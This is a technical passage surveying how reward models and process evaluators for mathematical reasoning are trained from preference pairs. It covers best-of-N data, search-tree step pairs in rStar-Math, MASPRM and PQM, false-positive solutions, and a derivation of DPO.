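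Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use the formula in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* to study another common method. Developers sample N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the winner. The loser is either the worst response or a random one of the rest. Here N is the number of candidates sampled for each training pair, not the number an evaluator chooses from at test time.

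The mathematics is simplest if the loser is a fresh random sample. Let F(y) be the share of samples that are no better than y. The best of N samples is y only if y is among them and none of the others is better, so when no single response is very likely, W(y)/L(y) is roughly N · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹. The ideal score is then

s(y) ≈ (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant

This puts responses in the right order for any N, but the margins depend heavily on N. The ideal margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. A large margin may therefore depend more on how the dataset was built than on how much better one response is.

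In practice, the loser comes from the same N candidates as the winner. The better response then always wins, so the ideal margins are infinite, as they are for perfectly separable answer-key pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for evaluators with bounded scores, the learned margins approach those of the independent case as N grows.

Large margins are useful because a small error in the scores is less likely to reverse the order. But raising N also narrows the range of comparisons, because nearly every pair then includes one of the very best responses and few contain two middling ones. In simulations, a large N worked best when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

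On UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, small values of N eventually matched large ones but never beat them. An evaluator trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the second dataset needed only half as many generated responses. A large N therefore makes sense when labels are expensive, and a small N when generating responses is the main cost.

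The choice of model that writes the candidates also matters, because the ideal margin between two responses grows with the share of samples whose quality lies between them. For reasoning, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a model that produces many nearly correct solutions, since these fall between plausible mistakes and full solutions. Their experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, supports this only indirectly. Adding more high-scoring solutions reduced accuracy, as they expected, but removing some middle-scoring ones increased it. They explain that the original samples were already strong, with typical scores close to those of the correct solutions in the test set. Which solutions count as middle-scoring depends on what the model already writes, so developers would need to check their own score distribution before following the advice.

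### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

In pairs built from an answer key, the solution with the correct final answer is labeled as better. The pen solution whose two errors cancel out would therefore be preferred to one whose only error is in the last multiplication. Researchers call a solution with a correct answer but flawed reasoning a false positive.

With these labels, the ideal score is the log-odds that the final answer is right, not that the reasoning is sound. Suppose that on some problem an unjustified shortcut gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a sound but laborious method does so 70% of the time because of arithmetic slips. The shortcut's ideal score is then 1.35 higher. No training pair corrects this directly, because two solutions with right answers are never paired.

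In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws in the right-answer solutions of a small model trained only on final answers. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In another 21 cases, the right result appeared suddenly after steps that didn't lead to it. When the model had to state an answer without reasoning, the right one was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers.

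Stronger models make the same kinds of mistake less often. On 32 questions where all of the small model's right answers had come from flawed reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the questions were chosen for being easy to answer correctly with flawed reasoning.

A reward model trained on answer-key pairs can still select false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the solutions that the Qwen2.5-Math reward model selected. As the number of candidates grew, more of the selected solutions had right answers and more were fully sound, but the gap between the two persisted. False positives were also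 more common on harder benchmarks. The reward model accounts for only some of these errors, because it can't select a sound solution if none was sampled. Best-of-N came much closer to its ceiling, the share of problems with at least one acceptable sample, when people judged the reasoning than when only final answers counted.

Evaluators may also rely less on the problem than expected. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that cutting the question short barely changed how well an ORM and a PRM chose among solutions, while shuffling the questions so they no longer matched the solutions hurt performance the most. This suggests that the evaluators mainly check whether a solution is coherent and fits whatever question is shown with it. Preference pairs do little to discourage this. Both solutions answer the same question, so an evaluator that detects the less coherent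 one will rank many pairs correctly without working out what the question requires.

### Comparing correct solutions with each other

One way to teach an evaluator about reasoning quality is to train it on pairs in which both solutions reach the right answer, which the standard recipe leaves out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a Bradley-Terry model on 103,000 such pairs. The model scores reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its final response.

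With no answer key to separate the two traces, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, has to judge which is better. Traces often explore several approaches, go back and recheck, which makes them hard to compare as plain text. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore first turns each trace into a graph by deciding which earlier steps each step builds on. It then compares the two traces on four questions:

- Is the overall structure free of needless branches and repeated checks?
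- Does the overall argument hold together and stay on the problem?
- Are the individual steps concise?
- Are the individual steps valid?

It reads a summary of the whole graph for the first two questions and the main path to the answer for the last two. It combines the four judgements into an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison several times and in both orders, and kept only pairs with a consistent winner.

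The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with 88.6% of the labels on pairs held back for testing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM trained to detect wrong steps, agreed with 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the labels, so these figures measure how well each model reproduces DeepSeek-V3.2's judgements, which mathematicians might not share.

More surprisingly, the evaluator also helped find right answers, although its training data contained no traces with wrong ones. When it picked the best of 16 traces from Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2024 competition, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of about six problems, averaged over five runs. A plausible explanation is that language models' traces tend to digress and contradict themselves when the models are failing to solve a problem, and the evaluator has learned to give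 lower scores for both flaws.

Zhang and colleagues also used the score in reinforcement learning, together with an answer checker. With v equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r = v · (0.8 + 0.2 · σ(s))

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a right one gets between 0.8 and 1, so good reasoning cannot make up for a wrong answer. Compared with using the checker alone, this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 44.0% to 46.0% on mathematics benchmarks and from 27.9% to 31.1% on broader reasoning benchmarks. The largest gain for any model was 3.9 points.

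The Qwen2.5-Math team had combined the two signals differently, with r = σ(0.5 · s) + v − 1. Right answers get rewards between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so right answers still always get more. But the evaluator has much more influence, since a right answer it scores badly may get hardly more than a wrong one it scores well. The formula also ranks wrong answers against each other, so training still has a signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

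### A recent recipe, and where its developers stopped trusting it

NVIDIA used a Bradley-Terry reward model alongside answer checkers to train Nemotron-Cascade, a family of reasoning models released in December 2025. Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from two public collections of human judgements, one with near-ties removed, and much of the rest came from the off-topic method described above. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, added a linear scoring head, and trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Longer training gave worse results. AceMath used the same batch size, and the same learning rate for its largest model, but trained for two epochs.

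Larger starting models gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion, and style influenced the smaller reward models more. Using a reasoning model as the base didn't help. Qwen3-14B scored 91.7% with its thinking mode off and only 46.4% with it on, compared with 93.2% for the older Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues also warn that the reward model with the highest benchmark score didn't always train the best language model.

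During reinforcement learning, the reward model is given only the final response, not the thinking before it. The developers also removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from this stage because they trusted answer checkers and test programs more. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on the AIME 2025 competition by 2%. Even without those prompts, training with the reward model improved results in mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive responses, which leave more of the length limit for useful reasoning.

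The next version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), dropped this type of evaluator. Its reward for human preferences comes from a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement.

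## How are pairs of reasoning steps built?

Two full solutions to a problem often differ from the first line onward, so a preference between them doesn't show where the worse one went wrong. Comparing single steps can locate the error. The usual method starts from a partial solution, samples several candidates for the next step, and compares them by how often each leads to the right answer. Two candidates that continue the same partial solution form a same-prefix pair. Another method ranks the steps within one solution, so it doesn't require alternative candidates.

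### Reading pairs off a search tree

Most of these methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree with the problem at its root and steps as its branches. Each round, or rollout, follows existing branches down from the root, adds new candidate steps, and continues to a final answer. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the search records this score for every step on the path. A step's value is the average of its scores, so a step with value v led to a right answer in a fraction (1 + v)/2 of its rollouts.

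Here is a possible tree for the pen problem after eight rollouts:

```
60 pens, 12 to a pack, £3 a pack
├─ A: 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs          4 rollouts   value  0.5
│   ├─ A1: 5 × 3 = £15           3 rollouts   value  1
│   └─ A2: 5 + 3 = £8            1 rollout    value −1
├─ B: 3 ÷ 12 = £0.25 per pen     2 rollouts   value  0
│   ├─ B1: 60 × 0.25 = £15       1 rollout    value  1
│   └─ B2: 60 × 0.25 = £12       1 rollout    value −1
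└─ C: 60 + 12 = 72 pens          2 rollouts   value −1
    ├─ C1: 72 × 3 = £216         1 rollout    value −1
    └─ C2: 72 ÷ 12 × 3 = £18     1 rollout    value −1
```

At the first step, A ranks above B and C, and B ranks above C. At the second, A1 ranks above A2 and B1 ranks above B2, but C1 and C2 tie, so they form no pair. A1 and B2 don't form a pair either, because they continue different partial solutions.

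Comparing two full solutions to the same problem cancels out the problem's difficulty. Comparing two steps that follow the same prefix also cancels out the quality of the earlier steps, so an evaluator can lower its loss only by learning about the new step. However, the scores at each branching point can be shifted by a different unknown constant, so the pairs alone don't determine how A1 should score relative to A or B1.

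The search doesn't divide its rollouts evenly. A common rule sends the next one to the step with the highest

value + c · √(ln(parent's rollouts) / step's rollouts)

The second term is larger for steps that the search has rarely tried. With c = 2, the totals for A, B and C are 1.94, 2.04 and 1.04, so the next rollout goes through B even though A has the higher value. As results accumulate, more rollouts go to promising steps, and the values of weak steps are often based on only one or two attempts.

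### Why the order can be right when the values are wrong

In the example, A is preferred to B even though B is an equally good first step. B's value is lower only because one of its two rollouts contains a multiplication error. Pairs built from a tree will always include some mistaken preferences like this, so the question is whether they harm the reward model less than the same errors would in pointwise training.

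Suppose one step leads to the right answer 75% of the time and another 25%, and each gets two rollouts. The measured success rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so each is off by at least 25 percentage points. Yet the better step ranks higher 74% of the time and lower only 5% of the time, with ties in the rest. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the better step ranks higher only 39% of the time and lower 24%. Sorting steps by measured success rate is therefore much less reliable when their true rates are close.

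This suggests discarding close pairs. He and colleagues keep a pair only if the two steps' success rates differ by at least 0.375. In the pen tree, this rule removes the misleading pair of A and B, whose rates are 0.75 and 0.5, and keeps the other four pairs. For two steps with true rates of 60% and 50% and eight continuations each, the filter would reduce the share of untied pairs in the wrong order from 31% to 20%, but it would also discard about three-quarters of all comparisons.

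Their tree grows differently from the one above. At each step they sample several candidates, estimate each one's success rate from fresh continuations, and extend the best. They also turn each pair of steps into a pair of full solutions, by adding a continuation that reached the right answer to the better step and one that reached a wrong answer to the worse step. The loss then compares the two solutions at every position from d, where they diverge, to the end:

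loss = −Σᵢ₌d log σ(s(better solution up to step i) − s(worse solution up to step i))

Only the first term compares steps with the same prefix. The later terms extend the preference to everything that follows, much as pairs of full solutions do.

He et al. trained an evaluator on about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K problems and had it choose among 64 solutions to each test problem. When Mistral-7B generated the solutions, the evaluator's choices were correct on 82.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.9% for a pointwise PRM trained by the Math-Shepherd method and 70.7% for a pointwise ORM. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 26.8%, 21.2% and 14.4%. With a stronger generator, WizardMath-7B, the evaluator's lead over the pointwise PRM shrank to less than one percentage point on both GSM8K (90.1% to 89.2%) and MATH (40.2% to 39.8%). The two PRMs were also trained on different data, so the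 loss may not explain the whole difference.

### rStar-Math

The best-known use of same-prefix pairs is in *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM called a process preference model. Each step in its search trees contains an explanation and a piece of Python code. The search runs that code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards any candidate that fails to execute. This removes some broken steps before their values are estimated, although code that runs can still carry out the wrong plan.

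In the standard setting, the search considers eight candidates per step and runs 16 rollouts per problem. For each step, Guan and colleagues take the two candidates with the highest values as positives and the two with the lowest as negatives, which makes four pairs. The positives must lead to a correct final answer and the negatives to a wrong one. In the pen tree, this would pair A with C and B with C, but not A with B.

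The rule changes at the last step, because solutions that are identical up to that point rarely end in different answers. The positives at this step are the two correct solutions with the highest average values, and the negatives are the two incorrect solutions with the lowest. These pairs don't have to share a prefix, so training on the last step is in effect outcome training. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect are excluded, as usual.

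Guan and colleagues argue for this design because search values are too imprecise to serve as training targets but good enough to separate good steps from bad ones. They point out that even experts struggle to tell the best of several correct steps from an average one, or to score several wrong steps consistently. Choosing steps from the two ends of the list avoids those judgements. The rollout counts support their caution about exact values, since 16 rollouts spread evenly over eight first steps would give each step just two.

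Choosing the steps with the highest and lowest values tends to select lucky and unlucky steps, though, because small samples produce extreme averages more often than large ones. A step whose only rollout succeeded has a value of 1 and outranks a step that succeeded in nine of ten rollouts. Requiring the positive step to lead to a right answer doesn't help, since a lucky step's rollout already reached one.

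The loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective, but the scoring head ends in a tanh function, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. The margin between two scores therefore can't exceed 2, whereas it would otherwise grow without limit on perfectly separable pairs. Easy pairs also keep influencing training, because a pair's weight in the gradient can't fall below 0.12.

Guan and colleagues repeated the process for four rounds on 747,000 problems, training a new solution writer and a new evaluator each time. In the first round, a 236-billion-parameter model wrote the steps, and it needed so much compute that they limited the search to eight rollouts and five candidates. From the third round, the evaluator also supplied a starting value for each new step, which rollouts then updated. Using the evaluator to help build its own training data could reinforce its mistakes, but they still checked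 the result of every rollout against the answer key.

With the same model writing the solutions, the four successive evaluators raised accuracy on MATH to 75.2%, 84.1%, 85.2% and 87.0%. Guan and colleagues attribute the first evaluator's weakness to values estimated from too few rollouts. So pairwise training still depends on the quality of the values, even if it doesn't need exact ones.

They also compared the final evaluator with two others that had the same architecture and used data from the same round:

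| Evaluator | Training | Use | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Pairs of solutions | Best-of-N | 82.6% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 92.3% |
| Value-trained PRM | Squared error | Tree search | 88.2% | 46.7% | 62.9% | 94.6% |
| Pair-trained PRM | Pairs of steps | Tree search | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 95.0% |

The ORM's low scores reflect the combined effect of scoring only full solutions and choosing among finished solutions instead of guiding a search. They are not evidence against pairwise training, because the ORM also used a pairwise loss.

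The relevant comparison is between the last two rows. The pair-trained model was ahead on all seven benchmarks in the full comparison, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The largest gap, on AIME 2024, is one problem out of 30, and the gap on MATH is six out of 500. The models also trained on different examples, since the value-trained model had to predict the value of every step in a solution, while the pair-trained model saw only candidates from the two ends of each list. Some of its advantage could come from leaving out the ambiguous steps, which a pointwise method could also do.

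The complete rStar-Math system raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8% to 89.4% on MATH with eight search runs per problem. The official 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 88.4% when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math reward model chose the best of eight solutions. The gap was much larger on AIME 2024, where rStar-Math scored 50.0% and the Qwen system scored 26.7% with 16 runs each. But the two systems did not use equal computation, because rStar-Math's search scored 32 candidates for every step and generated an average of 15,693 tokens per AIME solution.

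### Comparing messages between agents

The same construction works when a step is a message from one AI agent to another. *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) studied small teams of language models that take turns in a fixed order. For mathematics, a reader extracts the facts, a planner proposes a method, a solver carries it out and a verifier gives the answer. Each agent sees only the messages it sent or received, but the evaluator reads the whole transcript and scores each new message.

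Yazdani and colleagues ran 40 rollouts per problem, with at most three candidate messages at each point, and backed up +1 or −1 from the final answer. At each branching point they removed duplicate messages, sorted the rest by value, and paired up to four from the top with up to four from the bottom, ignoring ties. They kept at most eight pairs per tree. The limits of four have no effect when there are only three candidates, so the main limit is the cap per tree, which allows at most 56,800 pairs from the 7,100 GSM8K problems.

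The evaluators were trained on comparisons because a search, like best-of-N, only needs a ranking. At test time, an evaluator guided a search with ten rollouts. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). All the agents were copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the evaluators had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| Evaluator guiding the search | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
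|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B ORM, cross-entropy | 66.8% | 45.3% | 66.2% | 40.2% |
| 1.5B PRM, squared error | 65.5% | 44.1% | 67.6% | 41.9% |
| 1.5B PRM, Bradley-Terry | 69.8% | 47.3% | 68.8% | 42.2% |
| 7B ORM, cross-entropy | 68.4% | 46.2% | 67.1% | 41.4% |
| 7B PRM, squared error | 73.3% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 44.4% |
| 7B PRM, Bradley-Terry | 82.9% | 51.8% | 75.2% | 45.5% |

The pair-trained PRM beat the ORM of the same size by 2.0 to 3.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 4.1 to 14.5 points at 7 billion. At 7 billion, scoring each message instead of only the finished transcript added 3.0 to 7.8 points. Switching from squared error to Bradley-Terry then added 9.6 points on GSM8K but only 0.3 to 1.2 on the other three benchmarks. At 1.5 billion, the PRM with squared error did slightly worse than the ORM on both mathematics benchmarks, so the whole improvement there came from the pairwise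 loss.

Bradley-Terry did better in all eight comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single gap. Several of the gaps are no larger than the variation between random seeds (typically 0.5 to 1.2 points). As in rStar-Math, the two losses also used different selections from the same trees. The squared-error version was trained on every message in complete transcripts, while the Bradley-Terry version was trained only on the chosen pairs.

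Results were less clear when the evaluator weighed the answers from five complete runs instead of guiding a search. The smaller PRM tied with the ORM on LogiQA and trailed it by up to 1.2 points elsewhere, while the larger one led by 1.2 to 4.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues conclude that their evaluator is most useful when a search makes repeated choices, and don't present it as a general replacement for ORMs. Without retraining, the 7-billion-parameter PRM still beat the ORM by 4.0 to 8.0 points under tree search when Llama-3.2-3B replaced the Qwen agents.

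### Building the tree afterwards

Searching for siblings takes a lot of compute. *MedCoast* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the tree from ordinary solutions that have already been sampled, in this case for medical questions. Two independently written solutions almost never share an exact first step, so the method groups first steps with similar meanings, then groups second steps among the solutions that share a first group, and so on. Siblings therefore have prefixes that mean roughly the same thing but may differ in wording, and a grouping error could put two different lines of reasoning on the same branch.

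Each group's quality score y is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the share of the group's solutions that end correctly, and the second is higher when the nearest correct ending is fewer steps away. Zhong and colleagues then give each pair a soft label, σ(y₁ − y₂).

The label makes y₁ − y₂ the target for the margin, so the evaluator learns to reproduce differences in value. This partly restores the dependence on accurate values that Guan and colleagues wanted to avoid, but the evaluator no longer learns a strong preference from a near-tie. If y were just the success rate, the label for A against B in the pen tree would be 0.56, and no label could exceed σ(1) = 0.73.

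The results depended heavily on the model answering the questions. On multiple-choice tests from the datasets used in training, replacing majority voting with tree search using this evaluator raised accuracy from 54.9% to 57.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 35.9% to 48.3% for Gemma-2-9B, but lowered it from 57.3% to 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice tests from other datasets, accuracy rose for all three models, by 3.5 to 19.3 points.

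### Ranking the steps inside one solution

A shared prefix isn't essential. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, who train an evaluator for paths through a database of linked facts, compare a sound path with a flawed one at the end and again at the position of the flawed path's first error. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, go further and drop the second solution altogether. Their method, PQM, compares each step with the other steps in the same solution. (The value-trained baseline in rStar-Math is also called PQM there, but it is a different method.)

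Li and Li define a step's ideal score as the log-odds that an ideal solver, continuing from that step, will reach the right answer. They assume that after a correct partial solution, this solver's next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong. They also assume that the solver is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a flawed one.

An example shows how an order follows. Suppose that after a correct step 1, step 2 is correct 90% of the time. Suppose also that the chance of eventual success is 0.8 if step 2 is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. The chance of success after step 1 is then

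0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

This is lower than 0.8 because the solver could still make an error at one more step. A later correct step should therefore score higher than an earlier one. Once the solver has made an error, each further wrong step should lower the score. If the solver recovers at the next step 5% of the time, its chance of success after the first wrong step is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135, which falls to 0.1 if the next step is also wrong.

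The same arithmetic explains why one gap in the order is much larger than the rest. Take a problem where the chance of success is 0.73 before the solver has written anything. With the same numbers as before, a correct step raises the chance by 0.07 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. The full order, from lowest to highest, is

last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ the problem itself < first correct step < … < last correct step

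To check this, Li and Li used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a stand-in for the ideal solver and sampled 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they rose as correct steps accumulated. This supports the order on average, but the order needn't hold in a particular solution, because the proof treats all correct steps at a given position as equally promising. A valid step that starts a long detour can lower the chance of success, yet under the theorem it still ranks above every correct step before it.

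The order requires only a label of correct or wrong for each step, so the method needs no tree and works on existing datasets. Let s₁ to sₖ be the scores of the correct steps in order, let s₀ = 0 stand for the problem itself, and let W be the set of wrong steps. The loss is

loss = −(1/k) Σₜ₌₀ᵏ log [ e^(sₜ) / (Σ_(q≤t) e^(s_q) + Σ_(w∈W) e^(s_w + ζ)) ]

This is a form of the Plackett-Luce loss. Each correct step competes against all earlier correct steps and all wrong steps. The term ζ (zeta), applied to the wrong steps, works like the required margin in Llama 2's version of the Bradley-Terry loss. Fixing s₀ at 0 also anchors the scores, so adding 5 to every step's score would change the loss, unlike with ordinary pairs.

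Suppose two correct steps score 0.5 and 1 and a wrong step scores −3. With ζ = 0, the three terms of the sum are 0.05, 0.49 and 0.69. Most of the loss comes from the order of the correct steps, even though the wrong step matters more for choosing a solution. With ζ = 4, the terms are 1.31, 1.18 and 1.09, and the loss pushes the wrong step's score down about 21 times as strongly.

This loss does not order the wrong steps, although the theorem ranks them. The training data came from Math-Shepherd, and Li and Li treated every step after the first error as wrong, so the later labels are unreliable. Accuracy usually fell when they included the order of the wrong steps, and changed relatively little when they kept only the first wrong step.

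They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PQM and with cross-entropy on the same data, and ranked solutions by their lowest step score. These are the results on 500 MATH problems with ζ = 4:

| Model writing the solutions | One attempt | Cross-entropy, best of 8 | PQM, best of 8 | Cross-entropy, best of 128 | PQM, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 33.6% | 36.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
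| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 30.4% | 30.0% | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 39.8% | 47.8% |

Li and Li emphasise an improvement from 39.8% to 51.4%, which PQM achieved with ζ = 2 on 128 solutions from the Llama model. This is the most favourable case. The cross-entropy evaluator got worse as the number of Llama solutions grew, and at 128 it also trailed an ORM, which scored 43.2%. On 128 solutions from each of the other two models, PQM beat cross-entropy by 2.0 to 2.6 points with ζ = 4 but did slightly worse with ζ = 2. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, ζ = 4 gave gains of 1.2 to 3.5 points at 128 solutions.

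PQM also guided beam search better than cross-entropy did. For a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on the MATH problems to 31.6%, compared with 26.4% for cross-entropy. For Eurus-7b-sft, it raised accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 24.2%.

The handicap seems essential to these gains. With ζ = 0, PQM's accuracy at 128 solutions was 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% for the three generating models, much worse than cross-entropy for two of them. (The reward models in this test were trained on 390,000 of the 440,000 solutions, which may explain a little of the drop.) The gain therefore came from a ranking loss that also forced a wide gap between correct and wrong steps, rather than from ranking alone. Every version that Li and Li compared kept the order among correct steps, so it is hard to tell how much that order contributes.

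An example in the PQM paper shows the wide gap. A solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 goes wrong at its fourth step. The cross-entropy model's estimate falls from 0.85 at the third step to 0.63 at the fourth, and is still 0.40 at the end. PQM's score, after a sigmoid, falls from 0.48 to 0.004 at the error. Oddly, the three correct steps have raw scores slightly below 0, the fixed score of the problem itself, although the theorem places every correct step above the problem.

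### What the evaluators respond to

A same-prefix pair shows that one step led to better results than another, but not why. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by splitting each step into a verbal part and a mathematical part that they could remove separately. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct described in words what to do next, and another carried out the calculation.

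They ran 500 rounds of tree search per problem, with six candidates per expansion, and kept only pairs whose success rates differed by more than 0.7. In the pen tree, this stricter threshold would reject B against C as well as A against B. They then trained four kinds of evaluator on the same pairs and used each to choose the best of five candidates at every step. Without an evaluator, accuracy was 78.5% on GSM8K and 31.2% on MATH.

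| What the evaluator read | GSM8K, DeepSeekMath base | MATH, DeepSeekMath base | GSM8K, Qwen2 base | MATH, Qwen2 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words and equations | 86.2% | 38.6% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| All equations, no words | 85.8% | 39.6% | 83.8% | 35.1% |
| Only the newest equation | 82.1% | 37.5% | 81.7% | 33.1% |
| Everything so far plus the next plan in words | 79.4% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 31.4% |

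Removing the words raised accuracy in two of the four settings and lowered it in the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant over 20 runs. The equations apparently contained most of the information the evaluators used.

An evaluator that saw only the newest equation still produced a good part of the gain, presumably by catching errors visible within a single line. Adding the earlier equations improved accuracy by a further 2.0 to 3.7 points. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the evaluators also check whether a new equation follows from the previous ones.

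The evaluator that judged the next plan before seeing its calculation helped very little, except on GSM8K with the Qwen2 base. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble assessing logic expressed in ordinary words. But the result may be partly due to how the pairs were built. The search assigned its values after the calculation, so a sensible plan could be ranked lower because the second model then made an arithmetic mistake, which no evaluator could reliably predict from the plan alone.

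The equations-only evaluator also improved the results of a larger model than the one that produced its training data. It raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 90.4% to 93.0% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 54.1% on MATH.

Guan and colleagues also noticed that their evaluator often gave high scores to steps that apply a known result, such as Fermat's little theorem or Vieta's formulas. They illustrate this with selected solutions but don't measure how often it happens. Search values would be higher for such steps if the steps bring a solution much closer to its answer, so the evaluator may have learned to recognise progress as well as correctness.

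Searches guided by Ma and colleagues' evaluators tended to choose shorter solutions, even though nothing in the training data directly rewarded brevity. Ma and colleagues suspect that their tree search hadn't explored promising branches enough. A preference for progress could also explain the result. A candidate that does two steps' work in one leaves fewer chances for a later mistake, so its rollouts may succeed more often than those of a more careful sibling, making it the preferred step in the pair.

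## How do DPO and SimPO turn a language model into an evaluator?

Any language model can score a solution by the probability that the model would write it. This probability is the product of the solution's token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. On its own, this score is a poor measure of correctness, because a common mistake can be more probable than an unusual correct argument. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), SimPO and ORPO train the model on preference pairs until correct solutions tend to score higher than incorrect ones, which makes the model an implicit reward model. To score a finished solution, developers run the model over the text once, without generating anything, and read off the probability of each token.

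Researchers designed all three methods to make chat models write better responses, and later used them to train evaluators. Some features that matter for writing responses matter less for scoring them.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual way of training a language model against a reward r. The model, π, should earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. For a given problem, the best π maximises the average, over the solutions y that it writes, of

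r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The second term penalizes the trained model for differing from the reference model. Its average is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Now define a new model, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

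Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise can be written using π* as the average of log(π(y) / π*(y)), minus log Z. The average is again a KL divergence, so it is lowest when π equals π*, and log Z doesn't depend on π. The best model is therefore π*, whose probability for each solution is the reference probability times e^(r(y)/β), divided by Z.

The next step is to solve this equation for the reward:

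r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z is the same for all solutions to a problem, and the Bradley-Terry objective depends only on the difference between two scores. When the formula for r goes into the loss, β log Z cancels:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

Training π on this loss fits the reward and the language model together, without reinforcement learning. The implicit reward is s(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which measures how much more probable the solution has become since training began.

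Suppose the reference model can write only two solutions to the pen problem, the correct one with probability 0.2 and an incorrect one with probability 0.8. Let their rewards be 1 and 0, and let β be 1. Then Z is 1.34, and the best model writes the correct solution with probability 0.40 and the incorrect one with probability 0.60. The implicit rewards are log(0.40/0.2) = 0.70 and log(0.60/0.8) = −0.30 (using unrounded probabilities). They differ by 1, as the original rewards do, and adding log Z = 0.30 to both recovers the originals. Halving β loosens the penalty, so the best model writes the correct solution with probability 0.65.

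Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the formula can represent any set of Bradley-Terry scores, once the scores for each problem are shifted by a suitable constant, provided the reference model gives every solution some probability. Only one shift works for each problem, because probabilities must add up to 1. This shift fixes where zero falls, but zero doesn't separate right solutions from wrong ones. Even if every solution to a problem is wrong, some will have positive scores unless all the scores are zero.

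Rearranging the margin makes the role of the reference model clearer:

m = β · [log π(w) − log π(l)] − d, with d = β · [log π_ref(w) − log π_ref(l)]

Since the reference model is frozen, d is a fixed number for each pair. It works like the required margin in Llama 2's loss, except that it can be negative. If the reference model already gives the correct solution a higher probability, π has to widen the gap to reach a positive margin. If it favors the incorrect solution, π can reach a positive margin just by narrowing the gap, even if the incorrect solution remains more probable. In the gradient, d changes only the pair's weight.

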